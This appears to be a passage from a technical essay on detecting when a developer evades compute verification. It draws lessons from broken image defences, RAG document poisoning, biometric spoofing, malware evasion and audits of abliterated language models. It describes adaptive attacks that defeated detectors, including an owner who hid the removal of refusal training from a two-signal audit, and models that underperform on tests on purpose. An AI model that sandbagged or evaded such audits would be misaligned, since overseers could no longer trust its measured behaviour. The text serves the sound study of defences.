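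Feature squeezing tests whether a model's predictions agree across versions of an image, and the attack defeated it completely. On CIFAR-10, manipulated images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for untouched photographs. A comparison can't detect an error shared by every version of an image, and likewise can't detect a joint shift of four compute signals.

### Thirteen defences tested again

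By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also attacked it, using their knowledge of how it worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them with known techniques. Three of the defences were ensembles whose designers had tried to make the members different. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each ensemble classified correctly under attack.

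| Ensemble | How its members differ | Originally reported | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | each learns a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | training rewards disagreement about the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | each uses a different numerical precision | 13.5% | 1.5% |

(EMPIR's re-test allowed changes only a third as large as the original test did.)

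The original attacks had been too weak. For the diversity ensemble, tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running it for 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different kind brought accuracy to zero. The reported accuracy of the error-correcting ensemble was nearly 40% against changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, which should have been impossible because changes that large can turn any image uniformly grey. The formula that merged the networks' outputs was numerically unstable and left the optimiser with no usable direction, a problem known as gradient masking that makes a weak defence look strong. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the networks without the unstable steps, most of the apparent protection disappeared.

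Another defence used two tests that seemed to conflict. It accepted an image only if random noise did not change its label and an attack could still change that label within a few steps. The designers expected manipulated images to fail one test or the other. Tramèr and colleagues made a manipulated image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, and the detector flagged none of the images. A developer may likewise be able to find a model that satisfies two compute signatures, even if they tend to move in opposite directions.

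One combination kept some of its accuracy in the re-test. It had a detector for each class, all trained on adversarial examples. At a false positive rate of 5%, its accuracy fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another. Even 37% is lower than the accuracy a single network achieves with ordinary training on adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to find the weakest part of a defence, keep the attack simple and check that the search has converged. They add that someone can build a weak defence that stops any given attack, so surviving a list of old attacks proves little. AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued nobody could do. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one agent broke 13% of the published image defences tested on its own, and another with a stronger model broke 21%.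 AI models have become much better at such work since those results in March 2025, so an evader's labour is a shrinking part of the cost of evasion.

Ensembles continued to fail in later tests. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) combined copies of an image at several resolutions, predictions from several layers and three separate models, and reported about 70% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Its fusion rule, CrossMax, rescales the members' scores and, for each class, uses a score below the highest, which, like a median, keeps a single extreme member from deciding the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which made the defence easier to attack, and then used the resulting attacks on the real defence. By searching longer and averaging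 over the defence's randomness, they cut the public version's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

The first version of that re-test had reported almost no robustness, because a bug let the attack make changes at least ten times larger than the rules allowed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the error and argues that the remaining robustness is not trivial. It adds that changes which fool a strong version of the defence often fool people too. In those cases the attacker has had to change what the picture shows, which is close to a conserved feature.

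*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for 12 language model defences. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### A blind spot shared by every layer

Defences can also fail together because they all rely on the same evidence. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence against attackers who plant false documents among those a question-answering system retrieves. The first layer screens each document, the second ranks the remaining ones by trust, and the third puts the question to three language models from different companies and checks whether they agree.

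On a public set of questions, the three layers cut a static attacker's success from 79% to 1%. The adaptive attacker changed only the formatting, no longer copying the user's question into the document and giving the document an ordinary title. All 500 planted documents then passed the screening layer, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

The static result had hidden how little the other two layers contributed. Every planted document had scored exactly 0.5 in screening, the lowest score that leads to a block, and all of that score came from the copied question. Without the copied question, the remaining layers relied heavily on agreement, and the planted documents supported one another. When all five retrieved documents were false, agreement among the three models reached 0.96, its highest level in the experiment, and 99% of the answers were wrong.

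Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from isolating the evidence, for example by answering from each document separately and then comparing the answers. They found that using models from different companies was not enough. A compute verifier can't easily isolate its evidence, because all four signatures come from one model that the developer prepared. Having four laboratories each measure one signature would guard against the laboratories' mistakes, but not against the developer's changes.

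Testing each detector separately may not reveal a weakness they share. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different alterations of an image it takes to fool a given share of a group of classifiers. With handwritten digits, groups that mixed architectures and training methods required more alterations than groups whose members differed only in their random starting weights. Training 20 varied classifiers on labels from one shared teacher greatly reduced the number of alterations needed to fool 85% of the group, though each classifier on its own was about as hard to fool as before. Signatures calibrated on the same few reference models could perhaps acquire a common weakness in a similar way.

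### Combinations that raised the cost of attack

Some combined defences come with a proof. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image thousands of times and returns the class that the classifier picks most often. If it picks that class with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a distortion below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the guaranteed radius R from 0.32 to 0.41. The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows, apart from a small chance of error because the method has to estimate p by sampling.

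*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) raised p by averaging the outputs of several networks, whose errors under noise partly cancel. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's, reaching 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. Averaging helps less when the errors are correlated, as it does with several compute estimates.

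These gains are no larger than the 23% that smoothing added to colour reduction on MNIST. But the 23% was measured against the best attacks that He and colleagues found, while a certified radius also covers attacks that nobody has found. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) trained each member of an ensemble with a different amount of noise so that attacks would transfer less. They report larger certified radii and higher certified accuracy on average, but the computation required grows in proportion to the number of members.

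Proven bounds also combine more safely than detectors do. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to one classifier and keeps the largest certified radius. Each radius is a valid guarantee, so the largest is valid too, and adding another method can't weaken the guarantee. If verifiers had several proven lower bounds on a model's training compute, they could use the highest, but no such bound based on a finished model appears to exist.

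It is harder to know how much diversity helps without a proof. According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a more varied ensemble leaves fewer alterations that fool most of its members, but a common way of making each member more robust also makes them more alike, so attacks transfer more easily. The paper presents a training method that reduces transfer and improves resistance to attackers who can't inspect the models. An adaptive evader who has both the model and the estimator is in a much stronger position than those attackers.

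### From images to whole models

Image attackers usually work under a cap on the size of the change, often 8/255 per pixel, since an altered cat must still look like a cat. There is no such cap on how far a developer can move the weights, as channel rescaling shows. The developer's constraint is that the model must stay useful. An evader who adapted the attack by He and colleagues would minimise something like

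L(a(W)) + c · max(0, Ĉ(a(W)) − τ),

where L, the altered model's loss on text, takes the place of distortion, and the second term penalises any estimate of compute above the level that the verifier will accept. A CIFAR-10 photograph gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust. A 70-billion-parameter model gives the developer 70 billion, and four signatures put few restrictions on them.

Other differences favour the verifier. Each attempt takes a developer far more computation than it takes an image attacker, because even checking a change means running a large model on a lot of text and on benchmarks. More importantly, the image detectors relied on statistical oddities that the attacker had no reason to keep. A compute estimator can include capability among its signatures, which the developer wants to keep, although a model that deliberately underperforms on tests would still evade that check.

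People who disguise malicious software face a constraint more like the developer's, because the altered file must still run and do harm. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) took this constraint into account in testing 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions. Ordinary ensembles did not reliably withstand adaptive attackers, but detectors trained on a carefully weighted mixture of attack methods did.

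## Biometric fusion and malware detection

In most of the image experiments, the attacker could change every signal the detectors used. Designers of login systems and malware scanners have had more reason to ask which signals an evader can change and what the evader loses by doing so.

### One faked trait can be enough

A biometric login system compares a person's face or fingerprint with a stored template and produces a matching score, which is higher when the two are more alike. Systems that combine a face score with a fingerprint score make fewer mistakes, and engineers commonly believed that they were also harder to fool, because an impostor would have to fake both traits. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) tested that belief.

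Their system used the likelihood-ratio fusion rule, which accepts a person if

p(face score, fingerprint score | genuine user) / p(face score, fingerprint score | impostor) ≥ t.

The likelihood ratio is how often genuine users produce a given pair of face and fingerprint scores, divided by how often impostors do. If the two scores are independent within each group, as Biggio and colleagues assumed, this ratio is the product of a face ratio and a fingerprint ratio. The system accepts a user when the ratio exceeds a threshold. If the score distributions for both groups are correct, no other rule accepts more genuine users for the same rate of accepted impostors.

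A fake makes the impostor distribution wrong. Suppose that the threshold t is 100 and that an impostor presents their own face with a copy of the target's fingerprint. The low face score is 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users, so the face ratio is 0.05. The fingerprint score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, so the fingerprint ratio is 10,000. The product is 500, which exceeds t, and the system accepts the impostor despite the low face score. The fingerprint ratio is so large because the designers estimated it from impostors who presented their own fingers and almost never scored that high.

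To measure the effect, Biggio and colleagues took scores for 517 people from a public collection from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They simulated a perfect fake by replacing an impostor's score on one trait with a genuine user's score. At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. These impostors knew which traits the system used but not how it combined them, so they succeeded without any adaptive search.

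A joint estimator of compute can have the same weakness. Suppose a verifier uses a likelihood ratio to compare the declared compute with four times as much. If the errors are normally distributed with the same covariance in both cases, this test is equivalent to setting a threshold on the inverse-covariance average. The evader in the worked estimator could defeat this test by changing quantization loss alone.

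### Designing for a range of fakes

Perfect copies are a pessimistic assumption. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, examined nine sets of real fakes, including fingerprints cast in gelatin, latex and silicone, photographs of faces, and wearable masks. The fakes generally scored higher than ordinary impostors but lower than genuine users. The researchers modelled each fake's score as

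S_fake = α · S_genuine + (1 − α) · S_impostor,

where α varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one attempt to the next. An α of 1 is a perfect copy, and an α of 0 is no better than presenting one's own trait. If a genuine score is 0.8 and an impostor's is 0.2, an α of 0.4 gives a fake score of 0.44. The model's two settings, the mean and spread of α, describe a whole family of fakes, including ones that nobody has made yet.

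For fingerprints, the mean α ranged from 0.08 for the weakest materials to 0.40 for latex and one set of silicone casts. For faces, it was 0.38 for masks and for photographs taken without the target's help, and up to 0.91 for photographs taken with the target's help. These values depended mainly on how someone made the fake and hardly at all on the sensor, the matching software or the people involved. If alterations to language models behaved as consistently, which nobody appears to have checked, a verifier could measure how far each alteration moves a signature in small open models and expect similar shifts in large ones.

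Biggio and colleagues then tested ten fusion rules on newer fakes that they had not used to build the model. The table shows the share of impostors that six of the rules accepted when each rule's threshold rejected 2% of genuine users.

| Fusion rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio designed for perfect fakes | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
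| Likelihood ratio designed for modelled fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Trained classifier designed for modelled fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Product of the two scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |

Designing the likelihood ratio for perfect fakes made it perform worse against actual fakes than the ordinary version. Designing it for the strongest fakes in the model helped a little. The rule that uses the lower score accepted the most impostors with fake fingerprints, even though it seems the strictest because both traits must match. Genuine users sometimes get one bad score, so to reject only 2% of them, the rule has to accept fairly low scores on both traits. A compute test that raises an alarm when any one signature is high has the same problem.

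The experiment does not identify a single best fusion rule. Results varied widely over 25 runs, and the trained classifier's 19.1% has a standard deviation of almost 30 points. The plain product had the lowest overall error on the new fakes, although nobody designed it to resist attacks. A more useful lesson is to choose a rule by testing it against a range of realistic alterations, including some larger than any seen so far. For compute estimates, that range would have to be wide, because an adaptive evader can keep improving an alteration.

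### Cheaper fakes and missing traits

Faking a trait has since become much easier. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that voice-cloning models trained on very small samples easily get past commercial speaker verification, and that detectors of synthetic speech struggled with synthesis methods they were not trained on.

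*Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) examines a technique, published in 2024, that generates a person's voice from a single photograph without any recording. An impostor could use the same photograph to fake the face, so fooling a system that combines face and voice may take much less than twice the work of fooling one that checks only one of them. Similarly, rescaling a language model's channels can shift both its weight spectrum and its quantization loss.

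Some biometric systems let users choose which traits to present, which helps people with an injured hand, for example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Flexibility Has a Price*, measured how this affects security when impostors use no fakes. Three traits (face, iris and hand) give seven combinations. The weakest combination alone accepted 1.21% of impostors, but 4.42% could get in through at least one of the seven. On a second dataset, of faces and voices, the increase was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

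Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier attack on likelihood-ratio fusion. When a system treats a missing trait as neutral evidence, an impostor can present only the traits that score well. A developer could similarly let a verifier query a model but withhold the weights. The verifier would then have at most the loss profile and capability level, and treating the missing spectrum and quantization loss as neutral would reward the developer for withholding them.

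### Features that malware has to keep

Someone who disguises malware has to keep the parts that do the damage, whereas an impostor can fake a fingerprint without losing anything. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied how much this constraint helps a detector of malicious PDF files.

A PDF is a collection of objects, such as pages and scripts, that refer to one another and can be arranged as a tree. SL2013, one of the detectors in the study, checks for 6,087 common paths through that tree. The path /OpenAction/JS, for instance, leads to JavaScript that runs when someone opens the file. Hidost, its successor, merges equivalent paths and uses 961. A third detector, PDFRate, uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as how often certain keywords occur. Tong and colleagues tested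 two versions of PDFRate, one that used the features' full values and one that recorded only whether each value was zero.

Robustness here is the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML, a program that produces working malware, fails to find a working variant that the detector misses. EvadeML starts with a malicious file, makes 48 variants by randomly inserting, deleting and swapping objects, and runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to check whether it still behaves maliciously. Of the variants that do, it keeps those the detector scores as most harmless and alters them again, for up to 20 rounds.

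To strengthen the detectors, the researchers repeatedly generated evasive examples, added them to the training data and trained again. Running EvadeML for this purpose is slow, so most research uses a shortcut, which changes the feature values directly without building any files. The simulated attacker minimises

f(x) + λ · Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where f is the detector's suspicion score, m is the list of features of the original malicious file, x is the altered list and λ sets the price of each change. Tong and colleagues compared this shortcut with a version in which the attacker could not alter conserved features, meaning those that the malware needs in order to work.

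| Detector | Original | Trained on free feature changes | Trained with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, full values | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

The free-change model is unrealistic in two ways. It lets the attacker delete the script that does the damage, so the detector trains on "malware" that could not work. It also penalizes every change equally, although a real attacker can freely add hundreds of harmless objects and may break the malware by removing one tag. Holding the conserved features fixed corrects only the first mistake, yet it raised robustness by 25 points for SL2013 and 30 for Hidost. For PDFRate, the free-change model was already good enough. The harm from an unrealistic model of evasion therefore depends on the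 detector's features, and a designer can measure it only by testing with attacks that produce working files.

### How to find a conserved feature

Tong and colleagues identified conserved features by experiment. They deleted one object at a time from a malicious file and ran what was left in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the object's path was not conserved. If the behaviour stopped, they tried replacing the object with one from a harmless file instead, and counted the path as conserved only if this also stopped the behaviour. They then pooled the results from many files and dropped any path that was dispensable at least three times as often as it was necessary. This left 8 features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the simpler version of PDFRate.

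The researchers could not have found the conserved features by statistics alone. When they used a standard method to pick the eight features that best separated malicious from harmless files, only three were conserved, and a detector built on those eight was easy to evade. Some of the strongest indicators merely reflect attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, and an attacker can correct them immediately. Some conserved features, such as the path /Pages, are weak evidence of malice because ordinary PDFs have them too.

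A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 4%. An attacker can also hide conserved features, because the PDF format allows names to be spelled in hexadecimal code, so that /JS becomes /#4a#53. The script still runs, but PDFRate's feature extractor does not detect it. This trick cut robustness to zero for a detector that used only PDFRate's conserved features. The detector that used all the features, and had been trained with the conserved ones held fixed, kept a robustness of 98%.

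Training against EvadeML alone was less reliable. Most detectors trained this way fell to 0% against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose which features to add, while those trained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%.

### A re-test from 2025

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt and retested the conserved-feature detector. The detector wrongly flagged 4.96% of harmless files in the collection that Tong and colleagues had used, and 12.59% of newer ones. It classified 94% of cases correctly under a gradient-based attack and 71% under a genetic one, though both attacks changed feature values directly without checking that the file would work. It caught only a little over half of the otherwise harmless files in which attackers had hidden a malicious script.

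The new detector from Liu and colleagues converts each object into a simple code, which a language model processes, and also examines how the objects refer to one another. It wrongly flagged 0.07% of the older harmless files and 4.8% of the newer ones, and caught every hidden script. Part of that success came from training the language model on the newer collection, without labels. A version trained only on the older files wrongly flagged 8.6% of the newer harmless files and caught 42% of the hidden scripts.

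The older detector's false positives rose because harmless PDFs had changed more than malicious ones. So a feature that violators still need can become less useful for telling them apart from honest users.

### What a developer loses by changing each signature

The table applies this distinction to the four compute signatures, ranked from easiest to hardest to change. The ranking is inferred from the cases above and from what is known about each signature, since nobody appears to have measured how hard each one is to change.

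| Signature | What the developer loses by changing it | How firmly this is known |
|---|---|---|
| Weight spectrum | Nothing, if the verifier does not undo channel rescaling; otherwise perhaps a little accuracy | Algebra proves that rescaling is free; the layer-replacement experiments changed only one layer at a time |
| Quantization loss | Little or nothing, since averaging checkpoints also benefits honest developers | Measurements on public models support it, but none of their developers was trying to evade a test |
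| Loss profile | Some ability to predict text, which customers of a chat assistant may not miss | The evidence is indirect and comes from models fine-tuned for other purposes |
| Capability level | Several months of progress, if the loss is real; much less if the model underperforms only on tests | The price comes from a fitted trend, and the cost of hiding capability from a compute test is unmeasured |

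The first two places could easily be reversed. A verifier can undo exact rescaling before computing a spectrum, and how hard it is to change what remains is unknown. To lower quantization loss, a developer has to plan ahead, either by saving checkpoints to average or by choosing a suitable training method. Both signatures resemble the missing author's name in a malicious PDF. They may vary with training compute among developers who have no reason to alter them, but the model would still work if they changed.

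It is harder to judge how well the loss profile resists evasion. Ordinary fine-tuning can shift the average loss by more than the violator needs to hide. Raising the loss specifically on tokens that a model learns to predict only in a long training run would probably harm its capabilities more, because those tokens may reflect knowledge that the developer paid for. An experiment could settle this by raising the loss on late-learned tokens and checking which benchmark scores fall.

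Of the four signatures, capability is the closest to a conserved feature, because giving up the extra capability would set the violator back about five months by Ho and colleagues' estimates. But the violator could train the model to underperform on tests, which, like spelling /JS in hexadecimal, hides the feature without removing it. Signals from outside the file, such as the energy used in training, might be harder to hide.

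The analogy with malware is imperfect because Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for binary values. A script is either present or absent, whereas a developer can lower a model's capability slightly and lose only a little. A verifier therefore needs to know how much the developer loses with each further reduction, which a cost-weighted estimator also requires.

Capability is not a good measure of compute just because it is hard to change, as a file is not malicious just because it contains /Pages. The malware results suggest keeping all four signatures and calibrating the estimator against simulated evaders who must preserve the model's real capability but may change anything else. The verifier would also have to recalibrate often, because algorithmic progress keeps changing how capability relates to compute among honest developers.

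## A two-signal audit of altered language models

Most chat models refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb, and "abliteration" is an edit to the weights that removes this behaviour. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 repositories with weakened safety training on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A site that wants to label such models has much the same problem as a compute verifier, because it holds a finished file that the uploader may have described falsely. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) combined two internal signals into a test for this purpose and then tried to defeat it.

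### Two signals and their sum

The test compares a suspect model with a reference, which is normally the original model that someone modified.

One signal, the activation gap, shows whether the suspect still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Hurtado ran the reference on 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones with similar wording, then averaged the activations at the last token of each. In every layer, the difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. A model's gap is the distance between its own two averages along r, averaged over the middle third of its layers:

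gap(M) = average over layers of (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) · r.

The signal is the ratio

ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(reference).

A ρ near 1 means the refusal mechanism looks intact, and a ρ near 0 means it is gone. Dividing by the reference's gap lets us use the same scale for model families whose activations differ in size.

The other signal needs only the weights. Subtracting a weight matrix of the suspect from the same matrix in the reference gives the difference ΔW. Its singular values σᵢ are the factors by which ΔW stretches its inputs along different directions. The signal is the largest one's share of the sum of squares,

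E₁ = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²,

averaged over two matrices in each middle layer. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give 9/11, or 0.82. An edit that moves the weights mostly along one direction has an E₁ near 1, while one that spreads its changes over many directions has a low E₁. Hurtado took the idea from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, who used the leading directions of the weight difference to detect hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced.

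To combine the signals, Hurtado converts each into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for a reference population, and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁).

The minus sign makes both terms rise when refusal disappears. Suppose that ρ has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the population, that E₁ has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the test flags any score above 0.5. Three invented models would score as follows:

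| Model | ρ | E₁ | z(−ρ) | z(E₁) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, gap looks intact | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.75 | 1.40 | 0.65, flagged |
| Altered, weight change looks ordinary | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | −0.40 | 0.85, flagged |
| Harmless merge of two models | 1.0 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20, passes |

### Results on 94 models

Hurtado listed 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families but could fully process only 71 on a single workstation. Qwen3Guard, a separate model that judges responses, classed 57 of them as uncensored based on their answers to harmful prompts. Hurtado compared these with 37 benign modifications: 26 fine-tuned models, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models. A second judge from another company agreed with Qwen3Guard on 55 of the 59 models it checked.

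The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. For the last three columns, Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on a family left out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of altered models caught and the share of benign ones cleared.

| Test | AUROC | Altered models caught | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both signals | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 90% (81–96) | 11% (3–22) | 0.89 (0.83–0.95) |
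| Activation gap ρ | 0.84 (0.75–0.92) | 83% (72–91) | 27% (14–43) | 0.78 (0.69–0.86) |
| Weight signal E₁ | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 72% (60–82) | 11% (3–22) | 0.81 (0.73–0.88) |

The sum's AUROC is 0.04 higher than E₁'s (interval 0.005 to 0.09), so the true gain could be tiny. The advantage is clearer on new families, where the sum detected 90% of altered models and E₁ detected 72% at the same false positive rate.

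That false positive rate is probably too low. Hurtado left out the 14 processed models that still refused harmful requests. Some of them may be failed attempts to remove refusal, which can also leave a concentrated change in the weights. In one control experiment, an edit that left refusal intact gave an E₁ of 1.0. So did an edit that strengthened refusal, and none of the 37 benign models had that kind of edit.

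### Signals with different blind spots

With a threshold of 0.5 on each signal, the activation gap caught 63% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 14% of the benign ones, while E₁ caught 90% and wrongly flagged 22%. At its best threshold, the sum of the two signals caught 93% and wrongly flagged 14%, so it detected more altered models than either signal alone and had the same false positive rate as the activation gap.

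The two signals miss different models. The gap is measured along a single direction, so it can miss an edit that removes refusal along several. It also does badly on models trained to reason at length before answering, because they may decide whether to refuse while reasoning, after the point where Hurtado measures the activations. Edits in both cases still leave a concentrated change in the weights, so E₁ detects them. The gap distinguishes edits that remove refusal from other edits, which E₁ can't do. The sum of the two signals missed only four of the 57 altered models.

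Hurtado also cites a correlation of −0.41 between ρ and E₁ as a sign that they complement each other. The minus sign is misleading, because removing refusal lowers ρ and raises E₁. With the sign of ρ reversed, the correlation is +0.41. Two signals that respond to the same edit will correlate across a mixture of altered and benign models even if their errors are unrelated. If the signals were normally distributed, with AUROCs of 0.84 for ρ and 0.90 for E₁, unrelated errors would give a correlation of about 0.38 and a combined AUROC of about 0.95, both close to what Hurtado found. If the errors had instead correlated at 0.5 within each group, the combined AUROC would have been about 0.90, no better than E₁ alone.

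A compute verifier could easily misread such a correlation. Across models trained with 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, any two useful signatures will rise and fall together. To learn whether combining them will help, the verifier has to subtract the true compute from each estimate and correlate the resulting errors.

### Dependence on a trusted reference

Both signals measure a difference from the reference, so the result depends on having the right reference. Choosing the wrong one by mistake does limited harm. When Hurtado compared an altered chat model with the version from before chat training, instead of with the unaltered chat model, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77 and the test still flagged the model. A deliberately false reference defeated both signals in both models Hurtado tried, and this took no training. Hurtado concludes that the reference must come from a source the uploader does not control, such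 as the original publisher's signed hash of the weights.

Tests work less well without a reference. Messenger's simplest test measures how many standard deviations separate a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and compares the result with fixed thresholds. It classified 10 of 14 models correctly, although two of the four errors may be due to faulty labels. One abliterated Gemma model scored 4.54, close to the intact original's 4.66. Comparing the two models' refusal directions revealed the change. Messenger reports that their similarity averaged about 0.84 but was below the pass mark of 0.80 in most of the layers tested. Another model complied with nearly every harmful request but looked intact on both tests. On Hurtado's held-out families, Messenger's test detected 35% of altered models without a reference and 42% with one, while the activation gap detected 83%.

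Zhong and Raghunathan tested a detection method with and without its reference, the original model. They monitored five models in which other researchers had planted a secret phrase that switches off refusal. Using the difference between the finished and original weights, they detected the phrase every time in all five. Using the finished weights alone, they still detected it every time in two models, but flagged only about 45% of the responses to it in two others and 7% in the last, which was no better than chance given a false positive rate of about 10%. They suspect that traces of the random starting weights hid the signal. Subtracting the original model removes those traces, along with everything else the two models share.

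An auditor can partly check whether a declared reference is genuine. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that naming the model an upload derives from is optional and unverified on Hugging Face, where more than 60% of models have no parent listed. The paper's tool compares samples of a model's weights with a database of well-known models, and it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in the paper's benchmark. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the tool would withstand a determined evader.

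Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a similar comparison to withstand function-preserving changes. They multiply the matrices at the entrance and exit of each block, which cancels any rescaling, and remove a component that all trained models of this type share. In tests on small models, their score separated descendants from unrelated models perfectly, and rescaling did not change it. But the score shows only that two models have a common ancestor, not which came first or whether someone altered the reference too.

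### An owner who knew the test

None of the people who made the altered models in the main experiment were trying to get past this particular test, so in the terms used for compute they were static evaders. Hurtado also acted as an adaptive evader on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, taking the role of an owner with full access to the weights and full knowledge of both signals.

The resulting model passed the audit with an E₁ of 0.29 and a ρ of 1.82, yet it gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts. It lost little capability, scoring 58% on a general knowledge benchmark, against 59% for the original model, and 51% on school mathematics, against 57%. Ordinary fine-tuning did not have this effect in six other Qwen models, where E₁ stayed high even as fine-tuning removed their refusals. Hurtado demonstrated the evasion on only one small model, so the result shows that such a model can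 exist but not how hard it would be to make a larger one.

The ρ of 1.82 is unusual, since an intact model should have a ρ near 1. A test that flagged very high ratios as well as low ones might have caught this model, though an owner who knew the rule could try to satisfy it too.

Neither signal measures whether the model answers harmful requests, which is the behaviour the owner wanted to keep. The judge that read the model's answers still classified it as unsafe. An owner evading this audit has to preserve that compliance, much as a developer hiding training compute has to preserve nearly all of the model's capability. Like capability, compliance can be hidden on a known test. Messenger notes that developers can train a model to refuse the prompts in well-known benchmarks while answering others.

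### Committed feature traces

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026), a joint statistic did better against informed attackers. The paper considers a company that sells access to a strong model but secretly answers customers with a cheaper one.

In Liu's scheme, the company must record the model's internal activity as it writes each answer. A public sparse autoencoder converts the activations at each token into a long list of features, most of them zero, and the company records the 32 strongest. It publishes a cryptographic hash of this record along with the answer. The verifier waits until the hash is published, then chooses some positions at random and asks to see the record for them. If the company has changed the record since publishing the hash, the record will no longer match it.

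The verifier scores the revealed features f against reference values μ, which it measured beforehand by running the genuine model on 96 test prompts:

z = average of |f − μ| / σ.

Here σ is the normal variation in a feature when honest companies use different software and number formats. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, Liu set the threshold at 1.509, the highest score in 112 honest runs. If those runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that the false positive rate was below 2.6%. But scores from the same session had a correlation of 0.88, so the runs provide less information than 112 independent runs would.

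Liu tested 17 attackers, and all of them failed. The strongest knew the test prompts, the threshold and the scoring rule, and trained a small substitute model to imitate the genuine one's features. The closest to passing scored 4.19, or 2.8 times the threshold, and its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.44 nats. Optimising directly against the score did not help attackers, and the best of three such runs scored 4.99. On two Gemma models, the strongest attackers scored 97 and 40 times the threshold.

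These attacks were cheap. The closest took 24 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about $0.32. Liu did not test attackers who retrain the whole substitute model, which a company that could save millions of dollars by cheating would have reason to try.

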